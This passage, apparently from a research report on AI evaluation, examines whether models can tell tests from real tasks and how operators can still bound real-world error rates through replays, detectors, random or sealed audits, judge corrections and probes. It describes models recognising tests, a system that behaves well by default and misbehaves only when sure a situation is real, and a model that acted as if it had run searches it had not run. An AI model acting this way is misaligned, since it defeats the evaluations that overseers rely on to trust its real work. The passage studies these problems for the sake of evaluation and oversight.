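A model can recognise a test from the task, such as an unusually dramatic request, or from the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible output. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these two sources. They took logs of UK AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had a language model summarise each task. They then used the summaries to re-run the tasks in an imitation of Claude Code, where another model played the user and made up the tools' responses. Since the tasks were roughly the same as the real ones, any clues that they were tests came mostly from the environment.

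They then showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one logged and one rebuilt, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did much better on the institute's actual safety tests, which gave them opportunities to sabotage research, and they often cited the high stakes as a clue. Souly and colleagues suggest that such clues may be unavoidable, because these tests involve situations in which people probably don't use the models yet. An operator whose test items cover the same subjects as the real tasks has less of this problem.

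Even 62% accuracy may matter, depending on what the model noticed. Accuracy on such pairs corresponds to an AUROC. Suppose the best possible detector had an AUROC of 0.62 on the operator's items. After 300 error-free tests, the upper bound on e_R would be 1.3% if the clue were a mark on 24% of the test items, but 25% if it were a mark on 24% of the real tasks.

Newer models are better at distinguishing tests from real tasks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which a model ranks the test as more realistic than a real transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. For ordinary simulated safety tests, the rate was 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

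Their remedy uses a copy of the tested model as a critic. At each step of the simulation, the testing model drafts four possible actions and revises each one twice using the critic's comments. The critic then picks the most realistic action in a knockout contest. This raised the win rates to 26%, 7% and 6%. Running the tested model inside the real coding software instead of an imitation also helped somewhat on coding tests.

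These tests still contained clues from the tasks themselves, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the experiment that held the task fixed. They started simulations from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each with its original. Whichever single method was used, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked out the simulation more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different methods and models, but the later result suggests that the near-chance scores didn't last long.

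Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. Judges' ratings of how closely each simulation followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's comments as critic mentioned the specific aim of the test 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. An operator who rewrites test items to look natural should likewise check that the known answers are still right.

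### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid inventing much of a test item by starting from real material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a testing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. On tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

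OpenAI has tested models by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then had GPT-5.2 classify whole transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, which ranged from safety scenarios to mathematics competitions and coding benchmarks. Most of the clues in its reasoning were obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py".

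If a system could detect these clues in the operator's items, the inflation factor would be at least 94.6/1.1, or 86, and 300 error-free tests would give an upper bound on e_R of at least 85%. For the replayed conversations, the detection rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so at most about 14%. The same calculation then gives only 94.6/86, or 1.1.

Replaying is harder when the model uses tools, because the tools' responses depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and another compared a real continuation with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator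 had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

A replay that looks real can still give the wrong error rate. In ChatGPT, some models used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues used replays to predict that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. Most of their other predictions were much closer, but this one shows that a difference in the environment can matter even if nobody would see it as a sign of a test.

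The operator's main difficulty with replays is that they don't supply correct answers. Williams and colleagues could use another model as a grader because they were looking for specific kinds of misbehaviour. An operator who can't check answers would still have to pay experts for correct ones or use old tasks whose outcomes are now known, and the dates in those tasks could reveal that they are tests.

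### What a detector can prove

An operator can train a detector to tell test items from real tasks by their inputs alone. To measure how well the detector works, the operator trains it on half of the items and checks its decisions on the other half.

Suppose the second half contains 150 test items and 5,000 real tasks, and the detector labels 2,000 of the real tasks and none of the test items as real. At 95% confidence for each figure, it labels at least 38.9% of real tasks and at most 2.0% of test items as real. The inflation factor is then at least about 20, so the ratio bound can no longer support a claim that e_R is below 5%. With only 150 test items, even a perfect detector could only show that the factor is at least about 50.

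A detector that fails to tell test items from real tasks proves much less than one that succeeds. Suppose the tasks are payment records with card numbers. The last digit of a card number is a check digit computed from the others, so a made-up number has only a one-in-ten chance of being valid. If the operator made up the numbers in the 300 test items, about 270 items contain an invalid one. A detector trained on 150 examples would probably not learn the check-digit rule, so it would find no difference. A system that can apply the rule could recognise 90% of the test items, which makes the inflation factor 10 and raises the bound on e_R to 9.9%.

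The operator should therefore use a detector that has at least as much knowledge as the system. A copy of the system is the obvious candidate, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used copies of the tested models as detectors. But a copy could hide the differences it detects to preserve the system's ability to spot tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and saw no sign of it, but they didn't investigate it.

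The comparison can mislead if the same detector is used both to choose the most realistic items and to measure how realistic they are. Ahlqvist and colleagues generated several versions of each test for Sonnet 4.6 and kept the most realistic. The versions they kept won 25.8% of the comparisons used to choose them but 17.6% of new ones. Comparing transcripts by different models can also mislead, because of the effect of writing style described earlier. *EvalDetectBench* found that this effect persisted even after the last nine messages of a conversation were changed. Style could also have affected the results of Souly and colleagues, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while the rebuilt sessions each judge saw were its own.

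### A field where clients can prove that tests are hidden

In blind quantum computing, the client needs only the equipment to prepare single quantum bits (qubits) and send them to the server. *Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (Leichtle, Music and colleagues, 2021) gives a protocol that hides test rounds among rounds of the real computation.

It applies to yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer answers wrongly with probability at most p, where p is less than one half. The computer entangles qubits according to a public network and then measures each one at an angle that helps determine what the computation does. Each qubit has one of k colours, and no two connected qubits share a colour.

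1. The client chooses d computation rounds and t test rounds and puts them in a secret random order.
2. In a computation round, the client prepares each qubit at a secret angle, chosen at random from eight. The client then tells the server to measure it at the angle the computation needs, plus the secret angle, plus a half-turn if a secret coin came up heads. The client can undo the effect of these secrets on the results.
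3. In a test round, the client picks a colour at random and makes the qubits of that colour into traps. All the other qubits are dummies, set randomly to 0 or 1, which isolate the traps from one another. The client can therefore predict what an honest measurement of each trap will show.
4. In both kinds of round, the server entangles the qubits, measures them at the angles it receives and returns the results.
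5. A test round fails if any trap gives an unexpected result. If w or more test rounds fail, the client rejects everything. Otherwise, the client accepts the answer that more than half of the computation rounds gave.

The server receives only qubits and angles. In a computation round, the secret angle makes the announced angle equally likely to be any of the eight, regardless of the computation. Given the announced angle, the secret coin leaves the qubit equally likely to be in either of two opposite states. A dummy is a qubit set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and according to quantum mechanics, no measurement can distinguish it from the computation qubit. Traps are randomized with angles and coins in the same way as computation qubits. The server therefore sees the same distribution in computation and test rounds, with a total variation distance of zero.

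A dishonest server must then spread its interference over both kinds of round without knowing which is which. To change the majority answer, it has to corrupt a share m of all rounds, where

m + (1 − m) × p = 1/2, so m = (1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p)

Each corrupted test round fails with probability at least 1/k. The protocol is therefore secure if the client sets the threshold so that

w/t < (1/k) × (1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p)

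With p equal to 1/3 and two colours, w must be less than 12.5% of t. If the proportions of d, t and w stay fixed, the probability that the client accepts a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of rounds. For 2,500 rounds of each kind and a threshold of 125 failures, the formula of Leichtle and colleagues puts this probability at no more than about 0.00005. Doubling all three numbers lowers that upper limit to about one in a billion.

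This proof requires the client to prepare the qubits correctly and keep the random choices secret. It makes no assumption about the server's computing power or motives, or about the kind of noise in its machine. A separate result shows that the client will almost always accept an honest but imperfect server if noise is independent between rounds and makes test rounds fail less often than the threshold allows.

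*Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (Abdul Sater and Ollivier, 2026) hides only the part of the computation that distinguishes a real round from a test. The circuits combine simple operations, which an ordinary computer can simulate, with "magic" states, which give the circuit its quantum power. The client makes the simple operations public but hides whether the states are magic. In a test round, the client sends ordinary states instead, so an ordinary computer can work out the right result. This reduces the number of qubits the client has to send per round, which depends on the size of the input and the number of magic states instead of the size of the whole circuit.

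*Where to Hide the Traps* analyses a version with only one computation round, which is closer to the operator's position. If the server interferes in the same way in every round, its chance of corrupting the answer undetected still falls exponentially with the number of test rounds, T. But if it interferes in only one of the T + 1 rounds, chosen at random, it picks the computation round with probability 1/(T + 1), and then no test round can detect the interference. This probability is the same as the one calculated earlier for a lone error among T + 1 exchangeable answers falling on one particular answer.

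### Why an AI system can't work blind

The quantum server can run a computation that is hidden from it. An AI system, however, usually has to read a contract to find a mistake in it, and the text may reveal that someone wrote the contract as a test. Perfect hiding would therefore require test items whose contents have the same distribution as those of the real tasks. Abdul Sater and Ollivier's method shows that a client needn't hide everything, but in an ordinary task, the details that reveal a test may be the same ones that the system needs to do the work.

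Encryption doesn't stop a model from distinguishing test items from real tasks. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting them, so an AI company could use it to answer questions the company can't read. But the decrypted answer is the same one the model would give to the plain text. A model that answers more accurately when an item looks like a test would therefore still do so.

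Fitzsimons and Kashefi also cite a proof that a non-quantum client can't delegate an NP-hard problem in this way with perfect secrecy from the machine's owner, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Homomorphic encryption avoids this obstacle by assuming that the owner's computing power is limited.

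Even perfectly hidden test items wouldn't give the operator the exponential guarantee. Leichtle and colleagues get it by repeating one computation and taking a majority vote, so a server has to corrupt many rounds to change one answer. The operator runs each of 10,000 different tasks once, so a single error is enough to make a task's answer wrong. Repeating each task wouldn't help much if the system makes the same mistake every time.

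### Statistical and computational indistinguishability

The quantum protocol's tests are *statistically indistinguishable* from its computation rounds, meaning the total variation distance between them is zero or negligible, so even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't tell them apart. If the operator's test items were statistically indistinguishable from real tasks, including in every feature that affects correctness, e_R would equal e_T.

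Cryptographers often accept a weaker standard, *computational indistinguishability*. Two kinds of item meet it if no program can tell them apart in a reasonable time with more than a tiny advantage over guessing, even if the total variation distance between them is close to one. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million-bit file. Only a tiny fraction of million-bit files can come from such a seed, so a program with unlimited time could recognise them by trying every seed, but no known program can recognise them in a reasonable time.

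This weaker property is enough to limit deliberate conditioning. A system that takes more care over tests has to compute from the input when to do so. If it took more care much more often on test items than on real tasks, it would itself be a fast program that tells them apart, contrary to the assumption. The argument covers only information in the input and fails if the system has a secret that helps it recognise real tasks, as in Srivastava's example of a code that testers can't forge.

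Whether the property also limits the difference in error rates depends on how hard the answers are to check. Let epsilon be the largest advantage that any fast program can have. Suppose a fast program can check answers. Someone could then build a detector that runs the system on an item, checks the answer and says "real" if it is wrong. The detector would say "real" for a share e_R of real tasks and a share e_T of test items, so

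e_R − e_T ≤ epsilon

If no fast program can check the answers, nobody can build this detector, and the two rates can be far apart without any conditioning.

Suppose the question is whether a particular pseudorandom generator produced a given file. The operator makes test items by running the generator on secret seeds, so the correct answer is always "yes". The real tasks are files of noise from a physical device, so the correct answer is always "no". A system that answers "yes" to everything gets every test item right and every real task wrong, even though it can't tell the two kinds of item apart. Without the seeds, nobody can check its answers in a reasonable time.

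The operator could expose this system by adding files of noise to the test. But sometimes people can construct only one kind of item. For example, a programmer can plant a security flaw in a large program but can rarely write a large program known to have none. The score then doesn't measure false alarms, as with the threat images at airports.

This makes computational indistinguishability least useful when the operator has no fast way to check answers, which is when test items are most needed. It guarantees similar error rates on test items and real tasks when a fast program can check the answers, but the operator could then run that program on the real tasks instead of using test items.

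### The cost of faking the world

A research project on the limits of AI evaluation, which includes the paper by Kovařík and colleagues, conjectures that convincing tests are harder to build for tasks that are more closely connected to the outside world. The project's essay *Entanglement* calls this connection "entanglement". A task's *minimum entanglement* is the least information about the world that a system needs to do the task to a given standard within a given amount of computation.

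The essay uses chess as an example. A robot that plays at the board sees the whole room, but a program that receives only the moves, or only the current position, can play just as well. Anyone who wants good advice still has to reveal something about the position.

Some tasks can be done well even when details are missing or invented. Someone who asks for holiday tips can get useful suggestions after mentioning only the country and that they like hiking. But a tax return with missing invoices gives the wrong total, so a tester has to invent a complete and consistent set of accounts to make it realistic. Realistic test items are hardest to make for tasks such as helping an AI company develop its next model, where a tester would have to fake an entire organisation's work.

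*The Argument*, which sets out the project's case, gives a reason to expect this to get worse. The tester must make every detail consistent with every other, while the system needs to find only one mistake, such as a price that doesn't match the market on that date. The system could also behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that a situation is real, so it doesn't have to recognise tests. In the earlier comparison of detectors with equal AUROCs, marks that appear only on real tasks also gave the worst bound. Live news and current prices could serve as such marks, and a system may need them to do its work.

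One objection is that the system doesn't know the whole truth either, so it might not notice a fake. *Entanglement* argues that spotting an inconsistency is easier than inventing a scenario without one. This is plausible, but real records also contain mistakes and contradictions, so a system that treated every inconsistency as proof of a test would mistake many real tasks for tests.

The conjecture isn't yet a mathematical claim. *Open Problems* gives no definition of minimum entanglement that it considers "both formal and right". It considers defining it as the mutual information between a task's solution and the state of the environment, but finds such definitions either too loose or too dependent on one formalism. The conjecture also needs a definition of an indistinguishable test, since a system that can ask follow-up questions has more chances to find a mistake than one that sees a single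 input. A theorem would then have to show that the resources needed for a convincing test grow very quickly with entanglement.

Complexity theory doesn't settle whether test items can be made indistinguishable from real tasks. In the planted clique problem, someone takes a random network and secretly connects a group of its points to one another. A large group is easy to find, but no fast method is known for finding groups below a certain size. So it is sometimes possible to hide a known answer in a realistic problem with little computation. It is unclear whether this can be done when the problem contains dates, prices and computer code that all have to agree with one another.

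They propose an experiment in which a tester tries to convince an AI system with web access that the date is a week later than it is. Versions range in difficulty from faking one software project's page to faking the whole internet, including markets and news. They have sketched the design but not built it. They say they would change their minds if someone built a generator that fooled the best detectors on realistic tasks at a reasonable cost.

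The tool simulator of Williams and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because it fooled a capable detector about half the time on complex coding work. But the detector was a single model, and the simulator had recordings of the original sessions and access to real systems. Copying a past situation seems to be much easier than inventing one. Copying also preserves realistic details that an operator might get wrong when inventing an item, but the operator must then find the correct answer, which would already be known for an invented item.

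## What do random checks of real answers add?

An operator who can't make test items look like real tasks can check some of the real answers instead. A *random audit* uses the random selection described earlier, but after the system has answered all 10,000 real tasks. An expert might need a day to find the correct answer to each selected task. If none of 60 audited answers is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the real error rate, e_R, is 4.9%, whether or not the real tasks resemble any test.

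### Why the system has nothing to condition on

While the system is answering, nobody knows which tasks the operator will check, so no feature of a task can show whether it will be audited. Suppose the system is careful with the 1,000 tasks that look most important and careless with the other 9,000. On average, six of the 60 audits will fall on the important tasks and 54 on the rest, so the error rate among the audited answers will tend to match that of the whole batch.

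If information about the audits reaches the system, it may answer every question more carefully. This doesn't weaken the bound, because the unaudited answers improve as much as the audited ones. But the error rate could rise if the operator later stopped auditing.

The bound follows from the draw alone. For this batch, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 485 wrong answers out of 10,000.

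For operators who must choose which tasks to check before the work arrives, *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a "sealed" audit. The auditor draws the positions of those tasks in advance and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the list but lets others verify later that it hasn't changed. This keeps the selection hidden from the system and prevents the auditor from dropping a task after seeing an embarrassing answer.

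deVadoss calculates how much this matters for a system that errs on 6% of real tasks. To pass, it must make at most 11 errors in 400 checks, which is meant to show an error rate below 5%. If the system recognises every separately prepared test and makes 60% fewer errors on them, it passes 74% of the time. In a sealed audit, it passes 0.2% of the time. These figures come from an assumed model of behaviour, not from an experiment with an AI system.

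Each check must also stay hidden from the system until it has answered. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's email might notice an expert requesting the files for a task the agent is still working on.

### Sixty audits or 300 test items

Three hundred test items with no errors give a much smaller upper bound, 0.99%, but it applies to e_R only if errors on tests and real tasks are exchangeable. The table compares the chances of seeing at least one error. The last column assumes that the system never errs on a test it recognises.

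| e_R | 60 random audits | 300 tests, exchangeable with real tasks | 300 tests, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 0% |
| 3% | 84% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 0% |

A small number of audits can expose a high error rate but is poor evidence of a low one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits to detect whether people are losing their understanding of research done by AI, and recommends choosing some of them at random. By its calculation, 17 audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate were 25%. But if the rate were 5%, 17 audits would find no failures 42% of the time, and a quarter with no failures gives an upper bound of only 16%. To get a 1% bound from audits alone, an operator would need about 300 audits with no failures.

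### What audits leave out

Some real tasks may have answers that nobody can check at any price. If these make up 20% of the batch, the operator can draw the 60 audits from the other 8,000 tasks, and the 4.9% bound then covers only those. The system could get all of the uncheckable tasks wrong, so the bound for the whole batch is

0.8 × 4.9% + 20% = 24%

More audits can't bring it below 20%. The system may recognise which tasks are checkable, so the operator can't assume that it does equally well on the others. For example, a proof is easier to check than strategic advice.

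Audits can also miss a small group of tasks on which the system does badly. deVadoss considers a group that makes up 1% of the work, with an error rate of 15% in the group and 2% elsewhere. The system still passes the 400-check audit 85% of the time. A guarantee for the group itself requires 312 checks within it, which means 31,200 in all unless the auditor can identify the group and draw from it directly. In a batch of 10,000, such a group has only 100 tasks, and the operator could check them all.

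The expert's check may itself be wrong. If the expert notices only a share s of the system's errors, 60 clean audits limit s × e_R to 4.9%, and so limit e_R to 4.9%/s. Experts in the study of teaching videos described earlier caught 44% of planted errors, which would raise the limit to 11%. Planting errors can test the checker as well as the system, but the estimate of s is reliable only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones. The operator can reduce the risk of missing errors by having the expert work out the answer before seeing the system's. deVadoss adds that the checker must be independent, because a company that judges its own system's answers can corrupt even a random audit.

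### Combining audits with test items

It seems natural to use the audits to measure the gap between e_R and e_T, and then to add that gap to the test error rate. But if all the results come from one batch, this achieves nothing:

test error rate + (audit error rate − test error rate) = audit error rate

Adding the estimated gap to the estimate of e_T cancels out the test items and leaves only the audit error rate. Adding separate upper bounds for e_T and the gap is worse, because the operator needs 97.5% confidence in each to keep 95% confidence overall. After 300 clean test items and 60 clean audits, the bounds are 1.2% for e_T and 6.0% for the gap, which add up to 7.2%, compared with 4.9% from the audits alone.

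An operator who trusts the test bound of 0.99% whenever the audits find no errors can report a false bound much more often than the intended maximum of 5%. Suppose e_R is 2% and the system never errs on tests. Sixty audits would find no errors 30% of the time, and each time the operator would report a false bound. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in statistical methods that combine a biased estimate with an unbiased one. These methods perform poorly when the bias is about as large as the random error in the unbiased estimate. Here the bias is 2 points and the standard error of 60 audits is 1.8 points.

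Test items do help if the operator knows something about the gap from elsewhere. Suppose that over 30 earlier batches the operator found 36 errors in 1,800 audits and 90 errors on 9,000 test items. The error rates are 2% and 1%, so the gap is one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.35 points. A new version of the system then makes 60 errors on 3,000 test items, or 2%, with a standard error of 0.26 points. If the gap hasn't changed, the estimate of e_R is 3%, and its upper bound is

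3% + 1.645 × √(0.35² + 0.26²) = 3.7%

Ignoring the gap would give 2.4%, and ignoring only its uncertainty would give 3.4%.

This calculation depends on the gap staying the same, which is doubtful for a new version that may be better at recognising tests. It also depends on the form of the gap. The earlier batches are equally consistent with real tasks having twice the error rate of test items, which would make the estimate for the new version 4%, above the bound. The operator should therefore audit the new version too. Five or more errors in 60 audits would occur only 3% of the time if e_R were 3%, but 73% of the time if it were 10%.

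Test items can also help if the gap is likely to be either negligible or large. Suppose the operator is worried only about a planted fault that would make at least a tenth of the real answers wrong. With such a fault, 60 audits would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the operator can reasonably rely on the test items to bound the rate of ordinary errors.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true answers

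Instead of using separate test items, the operator can have another AI model judge all the real answers. The judge will make mistakes, but random audits can measure them on the same kind of task. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea for many kinds of estimate. For an average, it is the "difference estimator" long used in survey sampling:

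estimated e_R = judge's error rate on the unaudited answers + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on the audited answers

Here, the "judge's error rate" is the share of answers that the judge marks wrong. Suppose the operator audits 600 answers and finds 30 wrong, a true error rate of 5%. The judge marked 48 of the 600 wrong, including 24 that were correct, so the judge's error rate on the audited answers is 8%. If the judge marks 9% of the other 9,400 answers wrong, the estimate is 9% + (5% − 8%), or 6%.

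This turns out to be slightly less precise than using the audits alone. The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge disagrees with the truth, and this judge was mistaken on 30 of the 600 answers, exactly as many as the system got wrong. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge a weight, w:

estimated e_R = true rate on audited answers + w × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on audited answers)

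With w = 0 the judge has no influence, and with w = 1 this is the original method. The best weight here is about 0.46.

| Method | Estimated e_R | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 5.0% | ±1.7 points |
| Original correction (w = 1) | 6.0% | ±1.9 points |
| Weighted correction (w = 0.46) | 5.5% | ±1.4 points |

With the weighted correction, the 600 audits give an estimate about as precise as 920 audits would without a judge. The gain depends on r², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 0.37 in this example. If the judge has scored far more answers than the operator has audited, each audit is worth up to 1/(1 − r²) audits without a judge. From simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if r² is below 0.2.

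A judge's accuracy is a bad guide to its value. When 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time but misses every error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half. This limit applies to an operator whose available judges are weaker than the system. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

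With few audits, choosing the weight is risky because the operator has to estimate the correlation from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data and 60 audits, the correlation must exceed about 0.13 for the weighted method to beat audits alone. They also find that using the same audits to choose the weight and calculate the margin tends to make the margin too small.

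If none of the 60 audited answers is wrong, the weight is zero and the normal approximation fails as it did for test items, so the operator should use the exact bound of 4.9%. Audits that find no errors are common when errors are rare. In the experiments of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), direct sampling with the available labels found no failures for most of the failure rates studied.

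The operator can't save money by replacing the audits with the 300 test items. The basic method assumes that the answers known to be right or wrong come from the same population as the rest. If the judge spots errors more easily in test items than in real answers, the correction will be wrong for the real tasks.

### Checking doubtful answers more often

An operator who wants to fix errors as well as count them can audit the answers most likely to be wrong. This makes the sample unrepresentative, but the operator can correct for it by also checking some of the other answers at random and giving those more weight.

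Suppose the system reports low confidence in 1,000 of its 10,000 answers. The operator audits all 1,000 and finds 80 errors. Each of the other 9,000 answers has a 5% chance of being audited, and the operator finds nine errors in the 450 that are selected. Each of those nine represents about 20 errors among the 9,000, so the estimated total is 80 + 180, or 260 errors. Correcting the 89 known errors would leave about 171.

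Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn this into a method that adjusts the confidence threshold as audits find errors, to keep the share of errors that escape auditing near a target, such as 10%. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are misleading, because random spot checks continue above the threshold. But it assumes that the auditor is always right.

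The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The expected share of escaped errors can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the size of the threshold adjustments and γ is the spot-check probability. If both are 0.05 and 260 errors are expected, the difference could be as large as 15 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and discuss a different measure for when errors are rare.

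### Narrowing the claim with TRACE

Audits can show that the system errs more often on real tasks than on tests, but not why. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure for investigating the cause and limiting what the developer may claim, called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation).

1. The auditor restates the claim in measurable form, such as "the error rate in real use is at most 5%".
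2. The auditor prepares the same tasks in test-like and ordinary settings, and has people and models try to tell the two apart.
3. The auditor collects other evidence of recognition, such as remarks in the model's reasoning.
4. The auditor runs the tasks in both settings, then removes possible cues one at a time to see which of them change the result.
5. The auditor rewrites the claim to fit the measured difference.

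For example, the operator could present the same 300 known-answer questions as an exam and, in separate sessions, as ordinary emails. Suppose the system gets six wrong in the exam and 18 in the emails. The exam result gives an upper bound of 3.9%, which seems to support the 5% claim, but the error rate in the emails is 6%. Under TRACE, the operator would restrict the claim to exam-like questions.

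Other claims can hold even when the difference is large. One genuine success is enough to show that the system *can* solve a certain kind of problem, though a large difference weakens a claim about how often it succeeds. If the auditor can't construct a credible ordinary setting, the claim remains undetermined.

A small difference between the two settings is less informative. The system may recognise the test questions from their content and take equal care with them in both settings, and the real tasks may be harder than any of the test questions. OpenAI's comparison with real coding records avoided the first problem but only partly avoided the second. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as ordinary use could make the audit meaningless. They have applied TRACE only to published accounts of past incidents. In the BrowseComp case, they conclude that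 the score shows what the model can do on that benchmark but doesn't establish how well it does ordinary web research.

### Probing the model's internals

If an operator can inspect the model's internal activity, a probe may be able to detect when the model is in a state that causes errors. Srivastava proposes using the probe to estimate how often that state occurs in real use, and using known-answer test items to estimate the error rate when the model is in that state and when it isn't. Together, these estimates give an estimate of e_R without any correct answers to real tasks.

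The method needs inputs from real use and a probe of known quality. Let the probe's quality, q, be its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so that q is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. Srivastava's theorem says that to estimate e_R to within a tolerance t, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have

18 / (q² × t²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number of test items. For a probe with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, q is 0.8. A tolerance of five percentage points at 95% confidence then takes about 61,700 of each. By the same kind of calculation, about 740 random audits would achieve that tolerance without a probe, although each would need a correct answer. For the probes described earlier that did no better than chance at predicting when a model marked an item as a test, q is about zero and no number of samples is enough.

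The theorem's proof also contains errors. Suppose the harmful state occurs in 10% of inputs, both in tests and in real use, and the system errs exactly when it is in that state. The true e_R is then 10%, but with the probe above, the published formula approaches −1.6% as the samples grow. A perfect probe avoids this mistake, but the proof also treats each state as if it had as many test items as the whole test set. If the harmful state occurs in only 0.1% of test items, the 39,500 items that the formula requires for a perfect probe include only about 40 that can be used to estimate how often the state causes errors.

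Random audits of real answers can find errors caused by a state that never occurs during the tests. As with the rare triggers described earlier, the test results give no information about such a state.
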